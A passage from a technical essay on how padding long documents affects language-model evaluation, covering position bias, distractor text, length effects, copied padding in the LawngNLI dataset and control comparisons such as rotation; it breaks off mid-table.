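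These results measure transfer from short to long text, not the effect of the padding, because every long premise in the test was padded, whichever premises the model had trained on. The padding could even have widened the gap, because models trained on short premises had never received an input that began with a copy of its own ending. Filtering reduces this problem, but duplicated paragraphs could still reach the model.

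Bruno and Roth acknowledge that the short premise also differs from the long one because it consists of the pages a judge chose to cite. It is therefore likely to contain less irrelevant text than an ordinary extract of the same length, and a model trained on such pages gets little training in finding the deciding passage. The result is still good evidence that training on these extracts was not enough for these models on legal text, but length may not be the only reason.

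### The missing comparison

None of the paper's tables compares the same model on the same examples with and without padding. On the 140 long-premise examples that workers had labelled, BART-large scored 67.2% against the automatic labels, about 20 points below its score on the full test. This drop can't be used to estimate the effect of padding because it could have several causes. The workers had read those opinions without padding, but the paper does not state whether the models also received them that way. The smaller test also differs from the full test in averaging accuracy across the three labels and in using examples from a different sample. Bruno and Roth mention sampling variation, although chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference with 140 examples.

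Results for longer opinions do not supply the missing evidence either. On the longer half of the test premises, ALBERT's accuracy without filtering was 73.3%, compared with 78.1% on the whole test, and BigBird's was 74.7%, compared with 76.3%. The padding makes up a smaller share of a longer premise, but longer opinions may also be harder, and ALBERT receives a smaller share of their text.

Later datasets do not seem to use the rule. Bruno and Roth announced scripts for rebuilding LawngNLI that would include the premises as they were before padding and citation removal. An evaluator could use these to run the same model on both versions of each opinion. The evaluator could also easily reimplement the rule from its description, but would have to choose an order for the copied paragraphs and decide how to handle short opinions.

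## Choosing the added text: copies, similar text or unrelated text

Bruno and Roth padded each opinion with its own last paragraphs, but they could have used paragraphs from another opinion, pages from a novel or a few thousand spaces. Any of these would have moved the opening by the same distance, but their effects on accuracy would have differed, because accuracy also depends on what the added text contains and how long the input becomes. In published tests, models given 30,000 tokens of padding have lost anywhere from none to most of their accuracy, depending on the text.

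### FLenQA: one problem with three kinds of padding

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, compared different kinds of padding on the same problems. Their dataset, FLenQA, has three true/false tasks with 100 basic problems each:

- Monotone Relations gives two comparisons and asks about a third. The problem about Julie, Julian and Samantha described earlier belongs to this task.
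- People in Rooms states that someone is in a certain room and that the room has, say, a marble floor. It then asks whether the person is in a marble-floored room.
- Simplified Ruletaker gives two facts and a rule. One problem states that Erin is furry and good, and that anyone big and good is tall. The statement "Erin is tall" doesn't follow, because nothing says that Erin is big.

The researchers used GPT-4 to expand each key sentence into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and they checked the results. A basic problem has two of these paragraphs, or about 250 tokens. They padded it to roughly 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens with text from three sources: copies of the two key paragraphs, paragraphs from other problems in the same task, or a continuous passage from a large collection of books. When they used other problems, they left out any paragraph that mentioned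 the same people or rooms, so the padding could not contradict the evidence.

The table shows the Julie problem at about 1,000 tokens. J is the paragraph stating that Julie is younger than Julian, S is the one stating that Samantha is younger than Julie, and each x is about 125 tokens of padding.

| Version | Order of the text |
|---|---|
| No padding | J S |
| Duplicates | J S J S J S J S |
| Key paragraphs first | J S x x x x x x |
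| Key paragraphs in the middle | x x x J S x x x |
| Key paragraphs last | x x x x x x J S |
| Key paragraphs apart, at random places | x J x x x S x x |

In the similar version, each x compares two other people. In the unrelated version, the x's are part of a book.

Levy and colleagues tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Average accuracy fell from 0.92 on the basic problems to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, a length far below the models' input limits. Since guessing would score 0.50, the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing. Some of the loss reflects a change in how the models replied. As inputs grew, some more often answered neither "true" nor "false", which counted as wrong, and some leaned towards "false".

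When the key paragraphs were together, accuracy was often highest with both at the end, after all the padding. So for these models, padding before the key paragraphs often harmed accuracy less than padding after them.

Levy and colleagues expected duplicates not to reduce accuracy, because copies of both facts appear throughout the input and there is no irrelevant text to ignore. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant padding. They report in one place that accuracy fell for all five models and in another that it fell for some of them. Position bias can't explain the drop, because the facts appear throughout the input. Duplicates can't measure position bias for the same reason, which is presumably why Veseli and colleagues used only distractor text.

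Unlike these duplicates, LawngNLI's copied padding repeats only the end of the opinion, so the deciding passage appears twice only if it is in that part. The FLenQA result is still a reason for caution with copied padding, since it shows that accuracy can fall even when the added text contains nothing new.

For most models, padding with unrelated book text lowered accuracy more than padding with similar paragraphs from other problems. This also surprised the researchers, who expected book text to be easier to ignore. They compared the two only with the key paragraphs separated from each other, so the result may not hold when the evidence is in one place, as it is when someone pads the front of a document.

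### Full articles in MuLD and LongBench

Two benchmarks lengthened an existing dataset with whole Wikipedia articles. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two articles, and the dataset supplies the relevant paragraphs along with some distracting ones. *MuLD* (Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2022) replaced each paragraph with its full article, added articles that these link to until the input had at least 10,000 tokens, and then shuffled the articles. The training inputs average about 23,800 tokens.

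Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, did much the same with HotpotQA and two similar datasets. They started with the full articles that contain the evidence, added articles containing the distracting paragraphs up to a maximum total length, and shuffled them all. The HotpotQA inputs average about 9,150 words.

This method produces natural text on related subjects, but it makes a poor padding test. Shuffling puts the evidence in a different place for each question, so the average score doesn't measure performance at any one position. To measure that, the evaluator has to record where the evidence ended up. Linked articles often mention the same people and places, so the added text may also contain the answer, and the evaluator should check for it.

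The models may not receive the added text. In Hudson and Al Moubayed's experiments on HotpotQA, software cut each input into 200-token chunks and gave the models only the ten that best matched the question. The scores therefore depend on how well the software found the evidence and how well the models read it.

### When padding competes with the evidence

A more recent comparison contradicts FLenQA's finding about unrelated text. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models for facts from invented biographies, which they placed among other invented biographies or among essays by the programmer Paul Graham. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a million-token window, accuracy was 7.9% lower among the other biographies than among the essays when the model had to find one fact, and 28.3% and 88.9% lower in harder tasks that required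 several.

One likely reason is that the biographies all use the same sentence patterns. If the question is about someone's hobby, every other biography that mentions a hobby contains a possible wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as more of the biographies mentioned the type of fact asked about, even at a fixed length. FLenQA's similar paragraphs contain no such wrong answers because they never mention the people in the question. That explains why they did relatively little harm, but not why book text did more.

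"Similar" can therefore mean several things. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them separately. Each input had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, and only one record held the answer.

| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject, different kind of fact | 100% | 100% |
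| Same format, different person or thing | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same surname as the right record | 100% | 98.3% |

A shared format did more harm than a shared subject or surname, although only Claude's fall of 11.1 points was statistically significant (margin of error 2.8 to 22.2). Related text was also more harmful in other recent tests. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages that a search system retrieved for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls, and models write longer reasoning, as distractors become more similar to the question.

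The largest losses come from text that contradicts the evidence. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave small open models a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96–100% even at 32,000 tokens when the padding was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With padding made of similar sentences about codes, it scored 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

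Most of the drop in scores came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97–100% with no such sentence and 25–52% with at least one. An input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of them. At that length, a person would have done badly too, because nothing in the text marked 4821 as the true code and the question had no single right answer.

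Padding taken from other court opinions could cause the same problem. The hypothesis that "the city" did not create a risk of harm might be true of Fort Thomas but false of a city in the padding. The label would then be wrong for the padded premise. A tester can reduce this risk by following FLenQA's rule and excluding text about the same parties. If a hypothesis names nobody, someone has to check that the added text is irrelevant to it.

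### Small amounts of closely related text

A small share of closely related text can do much of the harm that a large share does. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of hard distractors. These were Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highly for the question but that did not contain the answer. The rest of the padding was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler beginning "The grass is green."

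For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of hard passages caused 58% of the total loss when the rest of the padding was the repeated filler. If every hard passage did equal harm, they would have caused 10%. The pattern was similar for most other combinations of model, dataset and length.

Gao and colleagues explain this by the way attention turns scores into weights. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a modest difference in score becomes a large difference in weight. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant text, hard distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than easy filler. A hard token therefore gets about e^5.83 ≈ 340 times the weight of an easy one. If hard text makes up a share p of the padding, its share of the attention that goes to the padding is

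340p ÷ (340p + 1 − p)

This gives 77% when p is 1% and 97% when p is 10%. At 10%, hard text already gets almost all the attention that goes to the padding, so replacing more of the filler has less effect. The ratio fell from nearly 3,000 when 1% of the padding was hard to about 60 when 90% was, so the first few hard passages had even more influence than this constant-ratio calculation suggests.

Mostly unrelated padding can therefore behave much like related padding. If the padding comes from randomly chosen opinions, some inputs will contain a closely related passage by chance, and those few inputs may account for much of the fall in accuracy. Scoring each added paragraph against the hypothesis with BM25 would catch many of these passages.

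### The effect of length alone

Even padding that offers no rival answer makes the input longer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of length by itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence first, then padding, then the question. In a separate run, they checked whether the model could recite the evidence and question word for word. With Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could do this at 30,000 tokens for 970 of 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU collection, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

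The essays might still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of spaces. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | −6.0 | −67.6 |
| Gemini | +6.2 | −3.9 |

Claude fell to 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model received a short problem with 25,000 spaces in the middle. It correctly calculated that x2 was 100, then replied that it could not solve the problem without the value of x2. Spaces have no meaning, but a long run of them is an unusual input, and a model may react to that as well as to the length.

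Masking was meant to remove this distraction too, by stopping the model from attending to the padding while still counting it in the position numbers. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues concluded that length itself reduces accuracy.

Liu got a similar result on MMLU, where adding 30,000 masked tokens lowered two other models' scores by 11 to 18 points. But on the secret-code task, masking the padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same padding did not lower it when the model could read it. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, which does not occur in training. If that is right, part of the loss comes from the masking.

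A smaller comparison on MMLU puts the methods side by side. Qwen2.5-1.5B had these scores with inputs of 4,096 tokens:

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Padding with spaces did by far the most harm, even though spaces seem to add only length. This result comes from one small model at one length, but it is a good reason not to treat blanks as neutral.

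Ordinary text can also lower accuracy in very long inputs. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues removed roughly 100,000 tokens of random Wikipedia text from the input but left the hard distractors (about 26,000 tokens) in place, and accuracy rose. It is safest to assume that a few thousand tokens of neutral text barely lower accuracy when the model only has to look up a fact, and that longer padding or harder questions need a control of equal length.

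### The same padding in front and behind

As with retrievers, the simplest such control is to put the same padding after the document, so the input is just as long but still begins with the document's opening.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 100 Korean sentences. To test whether low scores were due to the length of the prompt, they added Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols, or a meaningless numbered list, placing each both before and after the original prompt. In the easier version of the task, this lengthened the prompts from about 2,400 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000.

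Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was the same under all eight conditions in the easier version and varied by 6.3 points in the harder one. The accuracy of HyperCLOVAX-Think, a Korean model, varied by 47.3 and 21.9 points respectively. English prose lowered its accuracy the most. In the easier version, the drop was 48.2 points in the worse placement, compared with at most 9.4 for Korean prose. The English text had fewer tokens and covered the same subject, so the change of language is the likely cause.

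Lee and Son don't report separate results for padding at the front and at the back, which limits what the test shows about position. Elsewhere they report a loss of only 15.1 points for the same model with English padding, but don't state the placement. If that figure is for the better placement, moving the same text from one end to the other changed the loss by about 33 points. A tester should report both placements for every kind of padding.

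A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without a version that puts the added text after the evidence. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) put passages from the same dataset only in front of the evidence, excluding any that contained the answer. As the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA and from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD. The fall could come from the evidence no longer being first, from the extra length or from the competing passages.

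For HotpotQA, Dhara and Sheth kept a single stretch of up to 256 tokens containing the answer. Each question requires two passages, so the other one may often have been missing. The model would then have had to recall the missing information from memory, and the result may reflect how padding affects that recall.

Padding after a document is also an imperfect control, because unlike padding before it, it separates the document from a question that comes last. Putting the question both before and after the text, as FLenQA does in its Monotone Relations task, should reduce this difference.

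### Padding for court opinions

Unrelated text has a drawback in NLI because a mismatch in topic is a cue for "neutral". If a model relies on the start of the input, its accuracy will tend to fall on entailed and contradicted hypotheses but may rise on neutral ones, which would hide part of the change in the overall score. A tester who uses unrelated text should therefore report accuracy for each label.

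Copied padding avoids this problem because it stays on the subject of the case and brings in no outside facts. For a test of position, though, paragraphs from other opinions are usually better, provided they involve different parties and don't bear on the hypothesis, because they match the document's style without repeating its text. Repeating the test with unrelated prose would show whether the result depends on the choice of text.

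| Padding | What it keeps constant | What it disturbs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of all the evidence | The information in the input | Length; the evidence is everywhere, so position no longer matters | To measure the cost of length when nothing is hard to find |
| Paragraphs copied from the document's end | Subject, style and facts | Repeats some passages, perhaps including the deciding one | As a safeguard against leading cues |
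| Similar text about other people or cases | Style and format | May offer rival answers or change the label | To test position in realistic conditions, after checking the text |
| Highly ranked passages without the answer | Subject | Competes with the evidence, even in small amounts | To test resistance to distraction |
| Full related articles in random order | Natural wording and related subjects | Position varies; the answer may appear more than once | To build a long benchmark |
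| Unrelated prose | The original evidence and usually the label | Subject and style; may suggest "neutral" | To test position without rival answers |
| One repeated neutral sentence | The original evidence and label | Unnatural repetition | To estimate the cost of length in simple lookup |
| Spaces or symbols | The original evidence and label | Unusual input that can lower accuracy by itself | Only alongside ordinary text |
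| Masked text | What the model can attend to | Leaves a gap in the position numbers | To study distance in open models, alongside the same text unmasked |

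## What copied padding changes besides position

When a model with a 512-token limit is given the start of the input, copied padding reliably keeps out the original opening, unless the opinion is so short that the copy includes it. Four of the seven models that Bruno and Roth started from had this limit, so the padding worked as intended for those four, at least in runs without BM25 filtering.

A model with a higher input limit still receives the opening, but about a page later. The copied text also changes other things about the input, and some of these can raise or lower accuracy as much as the change in position.

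### What a model can learn from the ending alone

ALBERT's scores suggest that one page of closing text is enough to answer most LawngNLI questions. The three ALBERT versions that predict three labels scored 78.1% to 78.9% after training on long premises without filtering. When given only the hypothesis, they scored 51.2% to 54.1%. Bruno and Roth do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on what text ALBERT actually received.

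Hugging Face lists a maximum input of 512 tokens in the model's configuration file, and the published scores are consistent with that limit. Bruno and Roth ran the models that they had trained on short premises once with the usual limit and once with a limit of 512 tokens. These are the results for versions without earlier NLI training:

| Model | Usual limit | Accuracy with usual limit | Accuracy with 512 tokens |
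|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 512 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| BART-large | 1,024 | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| BigBird-base | 4,096 | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| Longformer-base | 4,096 | 54.1% | 60.4% |

ALBERT's score did not change, as expected if its limit was already 512. The other three models scored higher, some only slightly, when the input was almost all copied text than when it included more of the opinion. This difference may have arisen because they had trained on short premises and handled long inputs badly.

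Bruno and Roth do not state which end of the premise the software cut, but in either case ALBERT received only text from the opinion's closing paragraphs. It received the first 486 tokens of the copy if the software dropped the end, or the last 486 tokens of the opinion, which are also in the copy, if it dropped the start.

With five BM25-selected paragraphs, the ALBERT version without earlier NLI training scored 85.2%, 31.1 points more than with the hypothesis alone. The closing text provided 24.0 of those points, or 77%. With the closing text, this version scored 73.3% even on the longer half of the premises, where 486 tokens are at most about a fifth of the text. The published figures imply that it scored about 82.7% on the shorter half.

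One possible explanation is that opinions end by stating the outcome. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) uses the end of each document to predict whether the Supreme Court of India accepted at least one appeal in a case, because earlier work had found endings helpful for this. But it keeps up to 128 chunks of 128 tokens (16,384 tokens), far more than a closing page. A LawngNLI hypothesis is also usually about a narrower point than who won.

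ALBERT's score does not require a stated outcome. With the hypothesis alone, a model has little basis for recognising neutral pairs, because their hypotheses come from the same source as the others. Suppose it gets its 54.1% entirely from the other two labels, by noticing which twin sounds less natural. If the closing text then reveals every neutral pair through a mismatch in topic, accuracy could reach

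54.1% + 33.3% = 87.4%

without any information about how the court ruled. Recognising 72% of neutral pairs, with no false alarms, would be enough for ALBERT's 78.1%. That may be optimistic, since the neutral pairs are about similar subjects, but the scores can't rule it out.

The premise-only scores don't settle the matter either. ALBERT scored 43.3% to 43.6% with the long premise and no hypothesis, against 33.3% from guessing. Because of the twin hypotheses, the model can only have learned to recognise neutral examples, so an announced outcome can't explain this. If r is the share of neutral examples that it labels neutral, and f is the share of other examples that it wrongly labels neutral, then

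accuracy = (1 + r − f) ÷ 3

An accuracy of 43.3% means that r is 30 percentage points higher than f. On short premises, which have no padding, the lowest ALBERT score was 48.9%, which puts r 47 points above f. Copying paragraphs therefore did not create the cue. It probably comes from how the program chose opinions for neutral pairs. The program searched the short premises for text similar to each hypothesis, so an opinion that resembles many hypotheses could become a neutral premise unusually often.

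One defence of copied padding is that the closing page was already part of the document, and a model that uses the court's conclusion is using real evidence. This defence is good if the dataset is meant to test legal inference, but weaker if it is meant to test the use of long documents, because a model can apparently score 78% from one page.

Copied padding can also hide truncation. Suppose a system cuts every input at 512 tokens without warning. Its accuracy would probably fall towards the 51–54% that ALBERT got from the hypothesis alone if a page of unrelated text came first, and the evaluator would notice. But the system could still score 78% if the padding were a copied ending.

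### The ending in both favoured places

In the earlier example of a 3,000-token opinion, the rule copied the last 620 tokens to the front. That text makes up 21% of the original opinion but 34% of the padded input. It also now appears at both the start and the end, the two places that models with a U-shaped curve favour.

The change in accuracy then combines a loss for the opening with a gain for the ending. Here is a hypothetical result for 100 questions:

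| Location of the deciding passage | Questions | Accuracy before padding | Accuracy after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Ending | 30 | 85% | 90% |
| All questions | 100 | 78.5% | 76% |

Accuracy on questions about the opening falls by 10 points, but the total falls by only 2.5. The gain for the ending could be much larger than it is here. In the photograph questions described earlier, one model's accuracy rose by 19 points when a passage containing the answer was added in first place to go with one in last place. For a model like that, copied padding could raise the overall score even though the opening had lost its advantage.

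This matters much less for a safeguard, since the padding still moves the opening out of first position. It also matters little for models that find facts equally well in any position. A tester who wants to measure position bias has to score the questions separately by the location of the passage that determines the answer.

The copy also puts the text out of order. The premise may begin with "For these reasons, we affirm", with no reasons before it. Many opinions begin by describing the lower court's decision, so a model might take the copied ruling for that decision and misread who won. Copying whole paragraphs keeps each one intact but does not prevent this mistake. No published test shows how often it happens.

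### What later text can draw on

In an unpadded opinion, a model with causal attention cannot use the court's conclusion when it encodes the statement of facts, because the conclusion comes later. Copying the conclusion to the start lets the model use it when encoding every later paragraph. Padding of the same length from another opinion would move the facts just as far without providing this information.

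Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested how much a second copy can help by sending the whole prompt twice in a row, so that tokens in the second copy could draw on everything in the first. They made 70 comparisons, using seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks, some of them in two versions. The models answered without reasoning step by step.

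Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, which is a fairly loose threshold. But if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses, so 47 gains and no losses is strong evidence that repetition helps.

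Repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, because with a single copy the model processes the options without the question as context. The most striking result came from an artificial task in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. It was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two.

The extra length did not cause these gains, since accuracy did not improve when Leviathan and colleagues added full stops to the prompt to match the length of the repeated one. The gains from repetition nearly disappeared when they asked the models to reason step by step, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 comparisons showing no significant difference. They suggest this is because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already provides a second copy.

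Copied padding, by contrast, repeats only the end of the document and does not repeat the hypothesis. The choice of text probably matters, because *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant overall improvement from repeating only the question, although some models gained up to 6%. That study tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question appearing one, three or five times.

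Repetition can also hurt, as the FLenQA tests with duplicated paragraphs showed, so an evaluator can't assume either effect from copied padding. If it helps, the gain can hide a loss caused by moving the opening.

This concern applies mainly to current models that generate answers. Six of LawngNLI's seven starting models are BERT-style, so each token can draw on the text before and after it, with or without a copy. BART also processes its input in both directions before producing output. The changed order therefore gives these models little new access to the conclusion, though the extra copy could still affect them in other ways.

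### When two texts match word for word

Repeated wording may also affect how strongly a model favours the first of two texts. The closest direct evidence is *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026), a small study of Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", followed by a question about which to use.

A model may favour one of the words or one of the sources. To separate these preferences from the effect of position, Fitch ran four versions of each prompt, swapping the order of the texts and the word each one recommended. The score e is positive when the model favours "Waterfall" and negative when it favours "Agile".

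Suppose a model has a preference of 0.5 for the word "Waterfall", a preference of 1.0 for whichever word the recent text recommends, and a preference of 0.3 for whichever word comes first. The four scores would be:

| Version | First text | Second text | Score e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old, recommends Agile | Recent, recommends Waterfall | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.2 |
| 2 | Recent, recommends Waterfall | Old, recommends Agile | 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
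| 3 | Old, recommends Waterfall | Recent, recommends Agile | 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| 4 | Recent, recommends Agile | Old, recommends Waterfall | 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.8 |

The position effect is then

(e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) ÷ 4 = (1.2 − 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = −0.3

The minus sign means that the model favours the first text, and the other two preferences have cancelled out. Cancelling them matters because, in a pilot without the full set of swaps, word preferences alone produced a difference of 1.58, about six times the position effect in Fitch's cleanest test.

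Fitch started with 15 pairs of project-management terms and kept the 13 that passed checks for problems such as a word longer than one token. Fitch tested each pair under ten conditions, which varied the labels above the texts and the wording of the texts. In some conditions, one or both texts contained a short phrase like "is Agile", because Fitch suspected the model might be copying the answer from such a phrase.

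All ten conditions showed a primacy bias. The table gives its size in eight of them, measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Labels above the texts | Phrase "is [answer]" | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "Document A" | Absent | 0.884 | 0.635 |
| Neutral | Present | 0.485 | 0.377 |
| "Official Guideline" and "Team Update" | Absent | 0.569 | 0.482 |
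| "Official Guideline" and "Team Update" | Present | 0.679 | 0.172 |

In the other two conditions, where the texts themselves also sounded official or recent, the bias was 0.205 with the phrase and 0.265 without it. The largest bias, 0.884, is about five times the smallest, 0.172. A model with no other reason to choose either word would choose the first with a probability of 54% at the smallest bias and 71% at the largest.

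The bias was larger in every row when the two texts had the same wording except for the answer. The clearest comparison is in the first row, where matching the wording increased the bias by a statistically significant 0.25 nats. In the rows with the phrase, the phrase appears twice when the wording matches and once when it differs, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of matching the wording.

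Copying a short phrase does not seem to explain the bias. Removing the phrase from matching texts increased the bias by 0.400 nats under neutral labels and made no clear difference under the other labels. The labels and tone of the sources had more influence than their order. In the last condition, without the phrase, labels and tone had an effect of 1.054 nats, about four times the position effect of 0.265. So a label such as "background material" above the padding could change an answer more than the padding's position does.

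If a similar effect occurs with copied padding, the copy at the front may influence the answer more than the identical paragraphs at the end. But Fitch's matching texts gave conflicting answers, whereas a copied paragraph agrees with its original. The study also used very short prompts and only one model.

The comparison of wordings has a problem too, because Fitch could swap which wording came first and average the results only when the texts differed. That averaging could have made the bias look smaller for those texts, so Fitch does not claim that matching wording causes a stronger bias. The fivefold range may partly reflect the same problem, but it is still a good reason to repeat a padding test with several prompt wordings.

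### A fixed amount of padding in longer inputs

The rule adds at least 512 tokens whatever the opinion's length, so in a longer input that minimum moves the opening by a smaller fraction of the total length. If position bias covers the first tenth of an input, 512 tokens would move the start of the opinion past that range in a 3,500-token input but leave it well inside in a 128,000-token one.

Padding can lower accuracy even when it shifts the text by only a small fraction of the input's length. Adding 100 tokens of office notices, less than 6% of the input, lowered Laya's accuracy by 22 points. If only the first few tokens have the advantage, even short padding can remove it.

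The two-layer attention example from earlier gives a sense of what happens between these extremes. The influence of token j in an input of n tokens, compared with the average token, is

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

Averaging this over the first 400 tokens of the document gives the influence of its first page. The last column shows how much that average falls when exactly 512 tokens go in front:

| Length after padding | Share of the input that is padding | Fall in the first page's influence |
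|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 26% | 55% |
| 3,500 tokens | 15% | 47% |
| 10,000 tokens | 5% | 36% |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.4% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.05% | 18% |

As the input gets longer, the effect of the padding shrinks much more slowly than its share of the input, so a small percentage of padding can still matter. But the effect does shrink, so the same 512 tokens can't provide the same protection at every length. The percentages are only illustrative.

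A fixed amount of padding still makes sense for keeping a document's opening out of the input of models with a 512-token limit, since that limit does not grow with the document. To test models with much larger windows, an evaluator would need several amounts of padding, chosen in proportion to the document's length.

### Models trained on padded documents

A model can learn where the opening has moved if its training documents have the same padding. The copy's length varies little. If the rule stops after adding a 150-token paragraph, the copy has between 512 and 661 tokens. The join may also be easy to recognise, for example where "The judgment is affirmed" comes just before an introduction of the parties.

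A model trained on LawngNLI could learn to give extra weight to text that starts about 600 tokens in. In other studies, retrievers trained on evidence in one part of a document came to favour that part, and many of the rankers that Boytsov and colleagues tested learned to use later text after training on documents that required it.

LawngNLI's results show no sign of an advantage from this. RoBERTa-large, with a limit of 512 tokens, could not receive the opening. BART-large, a model of similar size with a limit of 1,024, would usually have received a few hundred tokens of it, assuming that the software cut the end of the premise. After training on long premises without filtering, they scored:

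| Earlier NLI training | RoBERTa-large | BART-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| ANLI | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| ANLI, then ConTRoL | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Average | 76.8% | 76.7% |

If the openings contained strong cues that the endings lacked, and BART had learned to find them, it should have scored higher than the other model, but their averages are almost identical. This is evidence against a large advantage from the openings. It doesn't prove that the openings contained no cues, because the two models differ in design and BART could have been worse at using the closing text, which would hide a benefit from the opening.

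This problem does not arise when an evaluator tests a chat model that has never trained on padded documents. For models that do need training, padding length should vary widely between documents. Even then, a model could learn to recognise an opening by its wording, wherever it appears.

### Duplicate paragraphs and BM25

Bruno and Roth do not mention removing duplicates, so copies may have taken up some of the five places in the BM25 selection.

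The copying also changes the scores themselves, because it affects how rare each word is. One common version of BM25 measures the rarity of a word as

ln((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of paragraphs and n is the number that contain the word. In an opinion of 20 paragraphs, a word that appears in only one of them has a rarity of 2.56. Suppose the rule copies four paragraphs, making 24. If the word is in a copied paragraph, it now appears in two places and its rarity falls to 2.20. If it is in a paragraph that the rule did not copy, its rarity rises to 2.75.

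A closing paragraph can therefore take up two places if it ranks high enough, but it is slightly less likely to rank that high. Neither effect seems to have hurt accuracy much, since filtering still raised it for every model in the main comparison. The wasted places could matter more for hypotheses that depend on several passages. Selecting paragraphs before adding the copy would avoid both effects, but the padding would then serve little purpose in those runs.

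### Labels checked without padding

The workers who checked LawngNLI's labels read the opinions without padding, so their results apply only to the unpadded text. The usual reply is that the copied text adds no new facts, so it can't change what the opinion entails. That argument is convincing for a reader who has the whole document and recognises the repetition.

It is less convincing for a model that receives only part of the input. The label may be right for the opinion but impossible to work out from 486 tokens of closing text. According to the workers' instructions, a portion read in isolation could suggest the wrong label, for instance if the opinion describes a claim and later rejects it. ALBERT received only such a portion, so some of its errors may have been reasonable given the text it had.

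Rechecking the labels on a sample of padded premises would show whether the repetition confuses people. In the original check, workers who chose "entail" or "contradict" had to paste in a relevant passage from the premise. Those passages could show how often the deciding text was in the opening, in the middle or in the paragraphs that the rule copies, but Bruno and Roth do not report where the passages appeared in the premises.

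## Comparisons that show what a result means

A lower score on documents with copied padding could come from the opening's new position or from a side effect of the padding. An evaluator can avoid some side effects by moving text already in the document. Another option is to add the same text in different places and compare the scores.

### Rotation

Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. If the cut comes before word 61 of a 100-word passage, words 61–100 come first and words 1–60 follow. Every cutting point is equally likely, so each word is equally likely to land anywhere in the passage. The length and the words stay the same, and the text breaks at only one point.

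The researchers trained models to rank passages for two sets of questions. In MS MARCO, the answer tends to come early in the passage. Its annotators chose from ten passages per question and may have favoured those with early answers. In SQuAD, where annotators wrote questions about a given passage, the answers are spread more evenly. These are the mean reciprocal ranks for two ways of using BERT:

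| Questions | Model | Training passages | Score on original passages | Score on rotated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Query and passage together | Original | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| MS MARCO | Query and passage together | Rotated | 0.357 | 0.355 |
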